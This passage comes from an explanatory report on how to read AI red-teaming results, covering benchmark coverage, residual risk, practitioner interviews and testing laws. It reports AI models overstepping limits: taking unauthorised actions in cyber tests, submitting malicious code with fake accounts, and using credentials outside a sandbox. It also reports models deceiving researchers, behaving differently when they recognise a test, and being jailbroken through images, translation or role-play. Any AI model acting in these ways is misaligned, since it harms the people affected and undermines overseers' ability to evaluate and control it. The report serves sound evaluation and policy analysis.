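The correction deals only with repetition. A set of 520 prompts about making bombs, none repeating another, would still count as 520 prompts after the correction but would cover only one kind of harm.

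Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, measuring similarity by the words used and by a neural network's representation of each sentence. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, while the benchmarks are supposed to contain harmful requests, which most people never make. The benchmarks could therefore be far from ordinary queries and still close to what real attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about how close they are to real attacks, because measuring that would require a large collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The comparison counts against using these benchmarks to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure,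 but not against using them to prepare for attackers.

### Rereading the invented statement

"Twelve testers, two weeks, 520 prompts" contains three numbers and almost no information about coverage.

| Dimension | What the statement gives | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Two categories, neither named | The full list, including what the testers left out |
| Users and languages | Twelve external testers | Their backgrounds and the languages they used |
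| Attack methods | "Prompts" | The techniques, and whether people or programs wrote the prompts |
| Length of conversation | Nothing | Whether the prompts were single messages or parts of longer conversations |
| Tools and connected software | Nothing | Whether the model could browse, open files or send messages |
| Model or product | "The chat model" | Whether filters and other safeguards were running |
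| Version and date | "Two weeks" | Which version, when, and what has changed since |

These numbers leave the amount of testing unclear. Two weeks could mean ten full working days for each tester (960 hours in total) or an hour on each of those days (120 hours in total). Conversations in STAR averaged about 16 turns. If each turn was one prompt, 520 prompts would fill only about 32 conversations of that length.

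The testing may still have been good, since twelve specialists might have chosen the most dangerous category and searched it well. The evidence doesn't support the parent's belief that they tried "pretty much everything" or the opposite belief that they tried very little.

### Failures that nobody has listed

A company could fill in every row of that table and still miss a kind of failure nobody had thought of. Does this make any coverage percentage misleading?

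Statisticians developed a partial answer for problems such as estimating how many species a survey has missed. Suppose testers take a random sample of real conversations and find 200 failures, which they sort into 30 kinds. Ten of the kinds appear once and five appear twice. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of failures, which gives 10/200, or 5%. Chao's lower bound estimates the minimum number of kinds not yet seen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which gives 100/10, or 10.

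The testers could then report that the kinds of failure they know about account for 95% of failures, or that they have found at most about 75% of the kinds (30 out of 40). Both are reasonable estimates from the same data, so "coverage" needs a definition even when the sampling is perfect.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to include situations that testers have seen too rarely to judge, not only those they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit on the total probability of unseen failures. The limit stays valid even if testers check results as they go and decide during testing when to stop.

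These methods work best for everyday failures. They assume that the sample resembles future use, which is reasonable for ordinary conversations over a short period but not for attackers who invent new attacks. They also weight failures by how often they happen, so a kind of failure that occurs once in ten million conversations hardly affects the estimate, even if it is the most dangerous kind. Finally, a new kind of failure is counted only if the person or model judging the conversation recognises it as a failure. A judge model that checks only for hate speech and weapons would miss bad legal advice.

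A percentage can still be useful if it comes with the list of categories it is based on. Outsiders can check a claim like "We tested nine of the ten categories in our published policy," and they can argue about what the policy omits. If they read only "We achieved 90% coverage," they may conclude that only a tenth of the possible failures remain, which no red team can know.

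## What risk remains after testing and fixes

The invented statement about the chat model ends with "No critical issues remain." This can cover only the problems the company's testers found, and users may still run into ones they missed, but readers could easily take it to mean that little can now go wrong.

To estimate the residual risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains in actual use, someone would need to know:

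- how often the model produces a harmful output when it gets a relevant request
- how many such requests people make, which is the exposure
- how often safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account bans, stop the output or the person asking for it
- how likely an output that gets through is to hurt someone, and how badly

Suppose people send a product 10,000 requests for dangerous advice each month. The model answers 0.5% of them, and a separate filter blocks 90% of those answers, so five reach users. If one in 100 of these leads to an injury, the company should expect about one injury every 20 months. The true rate could be higher, because a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get an answer from the model may also get past the filter.

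The number of unfixed findings doesn't measure residual risk. If testers spent only an afternoon on a system, it may have no unfixed findings and still have a high residual risk. Another system may have 50 unfixed findings and less residual risk, if all 50 are minor and testers spent six months looking for something worse.

The same model can also carry different risks in different products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, points out that using a language model to summarise patient records is much riskier than using the same model to help with creative writing.

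Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has weaker safeguards, but organisations must apply for access and users are vetted, so it isn't obvious which product carries more risk.

A test of the model alone would also miss some of the answers Fable's users get. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true if most of the earlier blocks were false alarms, but the number of blocks doesn't show whether they were.

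### Rounds of breaking and fixing

Red teaming doesn't make a system safer until someone acts on the results, though people often take it as a guarantee. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes.

A company can also know about a failure without having fixed it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described both tendencies.

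Microsoft used "break-fix cycles" to make its Phi-3 language models safer. In each cycle, the red team attacks the system and the developers fix the problems it finds, until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix may introduce new risks. They suggest that "purple teaming", in which people attack and defend the system continually, may work better than a single round.

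If a system has 48 weaknesses and each round of testing and fixes removes half of those left, one round leaves 24 and four rounds leave three. Real testing is less regular, because testers find the easy weaknesses first and fixes can add new ones. But a weakness that skilled testers missed four times is probably hard for attackers to find too.

### What a fix covers

According to the invented statement, the company fixed the "one way past the safeguards" its testers found. Whether the fix prevents every failure of that kind depends on what the company changed, but a reader might assume that it does.

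In ordinary software, engineers can often tell what risk remains after a fix. Microsoft's red team found that an AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which could let attackers reach the service's internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage from similar flaws that nobody has found.

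It is harder to be confident that a language model has been fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that testers who find a prompt that draws a harmful answer may not know how often it works, why it works, or which other prompts would do the same. One model Microsoft tested usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image. A fix that dealt only with typed requests would not have stopped the ones placed in images.

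Kaur uses "behavioral safety" to mean that a model refuses particular wordings of a harmful request, and "structural safety" to mean that it avoids the harm however someone asks. Attackers have exploited the difference by putting requests into the past tense, translating or encoding them, or presenting them as role-play.

But safety training sometimes works more broadly than its developers expected. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models only in English, and the red team found that the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training text.

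Readers therefore can't assume that a fix covers only one prompt, or that it covers every similar one. Testers can find out how much it covers by attacking again with wordings, languages and formats that the developers didn't use when making the fix. Nothing in the invented statement indicates that anyone did this.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such a prompt harder to find but can't ensure that none exists. This result applies only to the model itself, and a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer.

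Their practical goal, taken from cybersecurity, is to make a successful attack take more time and money than it is worth to the attacker. In January 2025 they judged that most models took little of either to break. In 2026, GAO's investigators still broke each chatbot in less than 12 hours. If better safeguards raised that to a month, many people would give up, though a well-funded group might not.

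Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that developers will contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions slipped into a model's input, much as they have contained buffer overflows. Buffer overflows are programming errors that let attackers write data outside the memory set aside for it. They were a major problem in the early 2000s and still occur, but developers have largely contained them.

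This is a sensible way to think about determined attackers, but it leaves out some of the risk. Once somebody publishes an attack, others can copy it with almost no effort or money. People can also come across a harmful answer by accident, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probably worse than the same answer going to someone who was trying to get it. Making attacks harder or more expensive also doesn't help much when a model misbehaves without an attacker.

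### What "no critical issues" describes

"No critical issues remain" describes the list of known critical issues, though it sounds like a description of the system. Fixing those issues makes the system safer, but a company can also clear the list without improving safety, by rating the issues as less serious or ending the test before anyone finds more.

Companies publish real statements like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This wording is better than the invented one because it describes what the company found. To judge it, readers still need to know how hard the testers looked and what they count as critical. The official in the invented interview took "critical" to cover anything that could get someone hurt, which may be much broader than the company's definition.

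Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, contains almost the same sentence about jailbreaks. The same summary reports that in multi-turn conversations, the model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. These results are consistent with the sentence about jailbreaks, but a reader who saw only that sentence would think much better of the model.

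### From a percentage to a number of failures

In the invented statement, none of the 520 prompts produced a harmful output, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. At that rate, a million comparable requests would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs. The true number could be far lower, because 0.57% is an upper bound.

The figure of 5,700 also depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". All 520 prompts were designed to elicit one kind of harm, which most users never ask for. In the table, "other requests" are ones that can't produce this harm.

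| What a million requests contain | Harmful outputs that a clean result still allows |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 like the test prompts | About 5,700 |
| 10,000 like the test prompts, and 990,000 other requests | About 57 |
| 100 like the test prompts, and 999,900 other requests | Fewer than one, on average |
| 10,000 seeking the same harm in a way nobody tested, and 990,000 other requests | Up to 10,000 |

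The last row has no useful limit because the test included nothing like those 10,000 requests. For example, if the testers wrote only in English and the safeguards failed completely in another language, the 520 prompts would still have produced no failures.

A change in exposure can alter the risk even if the system stays the same. If a company doubles its users and the mix of requests stays the same, it should expect twice as many harmful outputs, even though the percentage in its report will still be correct.

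### How much risk is acceptable

Someone who knew the residual risk exactly would still have to decide whether to accept it. Kaur offers a decision rule that separates this choice from the evidence. It compares two mistakes, releasing an unsafe system and needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and favours release when

P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

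Let *L* be the loss from a wrong release divided by the loss from a needless delay. The rule then requires the odds that the system is unsafe to be at most 1/*L*. The odds after a test equal the prior odds *O* multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*).

Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a system is safe and thinks a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, the likelihood ratio must fall to 0.01, which leaves about a 1% chance that the system is unsafe. This takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. As before, Kaur assumes that a safe system would fail half as often as an unsafe one and that the trials are roughly independent.

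The same formula gives the number of clean trials for people with other values or other starting beliefs.

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a delay | Starting chance that the system is unsafe | Clean trials needed at a 1% rate | Clean trials needed at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 458 | 4,602 |
| 100 times | 50% | 915 | 9,204 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 1,372 | 13,806 |
| 100 times | 10% | 478 | 4,813 |

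If the unsafe rate is 1%, the 520 clean prompts are enough for someone who puts the cost ratio at 10 and starts with even odds, but not for someone who puts it at 100. These two people could disagree about releasing the model without either having a misconception.

Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials needed by only about 50%, while lowering the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. The failure rate that counts as unsafe therefore matters more here than the cost ratio, and choosing it is also a value judgement.

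The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. A company bears much of the loss from a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a wrong release. The rule also allows only two options, but a company could instead release a system to a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

### Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rates the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting in ways their developers did not intend, known as misalignment. In November 2026 it kept this rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. The rating doesn't cover everyday errors, and Anthropic separately assesses the risk that people will misuse a model for biological or chemical weapons.

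The rating had been lower earlier in the year. It was "very low" for Mythos 5, released in June, although the system card's summary mistakenly listed it as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on June 25. In the UK institute's July test, Mythos 5 had internet access, ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and tried to attack real people. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

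In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The rate of nine in 43, about 21%, is not an estimate of how often ordinary users of Fable would see such behaviour, because they work under very different conditions.

By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It did not say that the new model was more dangerous than the old one. Readers may assume from a higher rating that the system became more dangerous, when the company may only have become less sure of its earlier judgement.

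Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weakened, these figures compare the models' tendencies but don't predict how often a model would break out of a proper sandbox.

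Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to cheema, such awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic and the UK institute had already disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would probably have reduced the remaining risk, whereas recognising the evaluation may have improved the test results without changing the risk.

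A 3.1% rate of bad behaviour in a test is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe, but only with further argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, among other things, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kind. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the unknown, pervasive kind. The risk rating therefore relies heavily on the belief that no such misalignment exists, which is the hardest claim for a red team to check. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

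Outsiders have had limited means of checking the argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, is based only on the August report. The reviewers could therefore check the report's reasoning but not the test records behind it, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

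Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. But he argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a new model crosses a threshold, though he thinks the decisions are usually good. His criticism has some force because a rating of "low" by itself could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

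After internal safety tests, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had led to such a decision, but this case shows that companies don't always release the models they test. It is weaker evidence about red teaming in particular, because internal safety tests can include other methods.

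*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond the tasks they gave it. Someone who read only the headline might think the model had done this to customers. We also can't infer from OpenAI's decision how likely the model was to cause harm if released, because OpenAI could have shelved it for a small chance of serious harm or a large chance of minor harm.

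The models OpenAI does release may still show such behaviour. They have met a standard that OpenAI chose, and another company or a regulator could set a higher or lower one based on the same test results.

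## What developers and external red teamers believe

Before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff had to decide what their test results meant. Outsiders seldom hear how people make such decisions, but three groups of researchers have interviewed people who do red teaming or use its results. The interviewers asked mainly about the work itself, so most of the evidence on beliefs comes from remarks people made while describing their jobs.

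### The three interview studies

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people between August 2023 and May 2024. The research institute Data & Society and a non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, ran the project together. The researchers began with people they knew and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees were company staff, academics, government experts, contracted testers, and students who had taken part in public events. The researchers asked them about the main difficulties in evaluating generative AI, their experience of red teaming, and what makes an exercise successful. They also observed three public events. The Alliance had helped to host one of these, at DEF CON in 2023, so the researchers had some stake in public red teaming.

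*Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China, recruited through social networks and referrals. Some tested their own employer's systems, two worked for outside testing firms, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The questions covered a typical day's work, ways of attacking a system, dealings with other departments before and after finding a risk, and stress.

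For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts that testers run against language models. They identified 107 candidates, mostly through two websites where researchers share data and code, and invited 76, of whom 22 accepted. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The interviewers read each person's published work first and asked about specific choices in it, which should have made it harder for people to idealise what they did.

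None of these samples is representative. Roles also overlap, since several of the Chinese interviewees both attacked a system and recommended the fixes. The researchers didn't set out to test what conclusions people would draw from a given result. Their interviews can show that somebody holds a belief but don't measure how common any misconception is among developers or testers.

### What red teaming is for

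Feffer and colleagues had found that companies use the term "red teaming" for very different exercises. In the interviews, practitioners also disagreed about the purpose of red teaming, which suggests that the inconsistent usage is more than loose writing.

Jasmine, who works on AI safety at a company, told Singh and colleagues that red teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models (most names in the study are pseudonyms). Will Pearce, a security specialist, thought that much of what people call AI red teaming is routine scanning that developers should have done earlier. In his view, red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". Sam, who works on responsible AI, disliked calling tests of offensive content "red teaming" because doing so treats ordinary users as adversaries.

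The job can also be much narrower than these descriptions. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on a bot that writes comments under social media posts, in a team of four who each watched for a different set of keywords. Another had written prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any term from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones, so a clean result would have covered only the listed terms.

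The main division among the dataset builders came from their training. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work among a practically endless number of possible ones. They cared about the attack success rate and the variety of their attacks. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as a classification problem, in which each output either does or doesn't belong to a category such as hate speech, and someone has labelled the right answers in advance.

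### What counts as a failure

Emily, another industry practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that a failure is a case where a person would say "this shouldn't have happened". Applying this definition requires choosing whose judgment counts. Pravin, who works on responsible AI, objected to giving crowdworkers a company's definition of harm because it overrides the values of people the company supposedly hired for their different perspectives. Paras, whose employer had brought him into red teaming, found lists of known harms useful but noticed that testers who have a list tend to keep returning to it.

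The dataset builders had trouble judging even single outputs. Two weren't sure whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had violated copyright. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another was working abroad and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home. Some outputs began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

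A model may also answer a question about building a bomb with wrong or fictional instructions. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that, for this reason, jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem." Counting any willingness to answer as a failure produces a higher attack success rate than counting only usable instructions, even from the same outputs. The people who calculate these rates know about such choices, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one was made.

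### Context, conversation and user

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook the context in which people use a system, the type of interaction, and the particular user. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners had studied only single messages and replies. Practitioners tended to assess risk for a generic population instead of specific groups such as children or older people. None reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming specifically.

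The Chinese interviewees were similarly vague about whom they were protecting. One mentioned teenagers whose mental health might suffer, and another mentioned only the customers of her company's shopping platform. However, one team learned why the user matters while building a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists knew how standard psychological questionnaires work in a clinic, but users who got them from an AI were often confused or dissatisfied.

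The dataset builders may still think that what they left out of their tests is important. One said that a model might resist the first message and be much easier to break later in the conversation. Another had shown that a model could refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then supply them after several messages that concealed the purpose. People who reused old datasets often did so because few others were available or to compare their results with earlier papers. Leaving something out of a test involves a misconception only if the researchers or their readers think the test covered it.

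### When a test is finished

Most of the practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed thought red teaming works best after other assessments and before release. Jasmine's team does it only for major releases, because a full exercise for every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. David, who audits algorithms, thought a test before release was not enough, because testers try as many things as they can but aren't going about their daily lives. He wanted a second stage after release to study how the system was affecting real people.

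Late testing is also a problem because a serious finding can delay a launch. In *Organization Matters*, 11 interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. One outside tester recalled that by the fifth day, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later.

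Another outside tester had worked on weather prediction software. His team made the system produce false reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might be good for publicity. The testers also found they could get into the underlying system and pause the sensors connected to the AI, and the defenders had no way to fix this. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Someone reading a report that gave only the length of this exercise would not learn that it ended partly because of what the testers had found.

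Red teaming has no natural end for people who see it as a search. One dataset builder said that no dataset could be representative, since new attacks keep appearing. Another thought his dataset was representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. Both could be right, because only the second was measuring coverage against a fixed list.

### What a clean result means to practitioners

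Paras compared red teaming to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. Someone who tests positive very probably has the disease, but a negative result can't reliably rule it out. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," he told Singh and colleagues.

The comparison is good, as long as people remember that a negative antigen test is still some evidence against infection. His second claim is harder to accept. Some companies in the Chinese interviews tested mainly to satisfy a regulator or an app store, and for them a pass was apparently nearly sufficient. Paras also said that a separate measurement phase after red teaming "proves whether a system is safe or not". But he said that what counts as measurement is "completely up for grabs", so it isn't clear why he expected so much more from it than from red teaming.

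Doubts about clean results are much older than chatbots. Singh and colleagues quote a 1972 computer security study by James Anderson, who wrote that if a tiger team fails to break into a system, we can say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". He added that no known tiger team had failed so far. This somewhat undermines his first remark, because if tiger teams broke into every insecure system they attacked, a system that withstood one would probably be unusually secure, unless the team was unusually weak.

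*Organization Matters* gives another reason for a clean result, "organizational inertia", in which testers find few or no risks because their organisation discourages close scrutiny. It cites a tester whose manager ruled out attacks that were already documented, and a researcher who thought that knowing how engineers had trained a model made red teamers less creative. Neither described a specific failure that testers had missed as a result, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

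Even so, pressure on testers should affect how much anyone learns from a clean result. Kaur's invented campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If managers persuaded the testers in half of such campaigns to hold back and report nothing, whatever the system is like, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 37%. An employee who knew that the testers had held back should ignore the result and stay at 50%, while one who knew that they hadn't could still lower the chance to 10%. An outsider who doesn't know which happened should put it at about 37%.

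### What happens to findings

A finding may start a long process inside a company. Paras said nobody can base a policy on one example, because colleagues push back. Staff look for similar cases and check whether they match a harm the company already recognises. If they don't, someone has to define and label a new harm, work he called "excruciatingly long". The company's priorities determine which problems staff measure first.

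Outside testers learn little about what developers do with their findings. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told consultants what they had done about the problems the consultants found. David had heard that developers might use his group's prompts to update the safety filters, and that the content policy might change, but he never learned whether either happened. Pearce thought red teaming was "kind of a waste of time" if developers had no process for acting on the results. These interviews took place in 2023 and early 2024, and companies may have become better at reporting back since.

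Information can also fail to reach the company. Contracted testers often sign confidentiality agreements, and some chose not to tell the company about a safety issue so that they could discuss it publicly later without breaking the agreement. A company's list of open issues may therefore omit problems its own testers know about, and its staff could honestly report that no critical issues remain.

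Practitioners didn't expect fixes to be final. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, said the comparison with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" here, because no definitive patch exists for a model. Gavin, a security specialist, said the solution is often to change the software around the model. Peter, who works on evaluation standards, thought findings might lead a company to fine-tune a model but not to retrain it from scratch, which costs millions of dollars.

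### What insiders and outsiders can see

Many of the differences between company staff and outside testers come from access. Staff may know how engineers trained the model and what happened to earlier findings. An outside tester may have only a chat window or a programming interface, and can lose that access. OpenAI banned one academic lab from its interface for violating the terms of use, although the lab's study of red teaming required it to generate harmful content.

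Staff don't see everything either. Jasmine trains models that customers then adapt with their own data, and she can't see what they do. Even when she knows exactly what her team fixed, she may not know whether the fix works in a customer's product. She said the people who know how to reduce harm are far "upstream" of those with the power to do so.

The scope of a test depends on who pays for it. Employees may get their targets from a manager, and testing firms often negotiate theirs with the client. Academics are freer to choose what to test but usually have to work with whatever access a company offers. In the Chinese study, some academics reported their findings directly to regulators, while the companies mostly avoided doing so.

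Both of the testers whose managers wanted the defenders to win worked for outside firms, so readers who take "external" to mean independent may be mistaken. Singh and colleagues explain that an auditor is supposed to have no conflict of interest with the organisation it audits, whereas a red team is supposed to help the organisation improve. The independence a red team needs is independence of mind. That is easier for someone like Emma, an academic who tests models for several companies and doesn't need the income, than for someone whose livelihood depends on the next contract. Philip, an expert on AI policy, suggested paying testers partly with government and charitable money.

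Other differences come from what people infer. The manager who ruled out documented attacks reasoned that the engineers would have fixed any attack that was already online. A tester could have checked this in a few minutes by trying the attack. An outsider who hears nothing after reporting a problem might conclude that the company did nothing, when it may have acted without telling them. David was more careful and said it "wasn't clear" what had changed.

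### Which of these beliefs could be mistaken

The interviews contain examples of all five kinds of difference that an interviewer would need to separate.

| Where people differ | Example from the interviews | Could it be a misconception? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of words | A dataset is "representative" if it has examples from every category in a taxonomy | Only if it makes someone think the test covered more than it did |
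| Facts of the test | Engineers have already fixed any attack that is documented online | Yes, if the attack still works |
| Inference | A measurement phase can prove that a system is safe | Yes, if "prove" means ruling out every failure |
| Trust or prior belief | Testers without expertise in AI may not produce valid results | No |
| Tolerance for risk | A company can aim to be the second least compliant in its industry | No |

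The researchers didn't check any of these statements against test records, so the manager's belief about documented attacks is unsupported, though nobody has shown that it was false.

The last example is less purely a matter of values than the table suggests. In it, an employee of a shopping platform said that the company put shareholders first and that the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience. The employee also predicted that regulators would go after only the worst offender. Someone could share the employee's tolerance for risk and still think the prediction was wrong.

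Zhì complained that companies recruit testers "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. But Grace, an academic who audits algorithms, said that because anyone can use a chatbot, ordinary people represent its users better than experts like her do. Experts make more sense for a test that imitates skilled attackers, and ordinary people for one that looks for failures in everyday use.

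## What policymakers and the public believe

Policymakers and the public usually see only the published account of a test. Researchers have seldom asked them what they think the test shows, although a few have interviewed policy staff who read AI evaluations. The other evidence of what policymakers believe comes mostly from the laws they have passed and the impressions of specialists who work with them. Many polls cover the public, but most measure whether people want AI companies to test their models rather than what people think a test achieves.

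### An indicator treated as a guarantee

CSET's account of its December 2024 workshop says red teaming gives an indicator of a model's potential to fail, but "that indicator is often treated as a guarantee".

This is the most direct statement about the problem from people who deal with policymakers, but it is only an impression. CSET doesn't say how often this happens or who does it. Workshop participants had probably seen the mistake in their own work, but they may also remember the few officials who misunderstood a test more easily than the many who didn't.

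It's also unclear whether "treated as" refers to what people believe or to what they do. An official deciding whether to approve a purchase, with only a red-team report as evidence, might approve it while knowing that the report guarantees nothing. To find out whether the official misunderstands the report, an interviewer would have to ask what failures the official still expects.

CSET gives some reasons why people might misunderstand AI red teaming. Red teaming is relatively mature in cybersecurity, but people at the workshop acknowledged that AI red teaming has no agreed best practices. An official who has commissioned security tests may assume that the AI version is equally well established. The term's meaning can also depend on which AI systems people have in mind. CSET notes that discussions of red teaming often leave out the specialised models that scientists use, so an official who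 hears that "AI models undergo red teaming" could wrongly think this includes a model for designing proteins.

Readers may also assume that the testers shared their concerns. According to CSET, a company may mainly want to prevent false outputs or banned content, while a national security agency may care mostly about society-wide harm. A defence official who reads "no critical issues remain" could take it to cover weapons when the testers examined something else.

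### What the laws require of testing

The EU's AI Act has the most direct wording on the subject. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". This duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). EU legislators simplified the Act in June 2026 but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

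Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | Adversarial testing, with documentation |
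| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports on each model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch | Transparency, a safety framework and incident reports |

California's law requires large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A statement like "no critical issues remain" could be literally true and still mislead people, but this rule would apply only if it was about catastrophic risk.

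New York's AI safety law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), one incident would have to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave one teenager dangerous advice would fall far below this threshold, so a parent who hears that a company complies with the law learns very little about the harms parents are likely to worry about. The public also won't see the incident reports that companies send to the state, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

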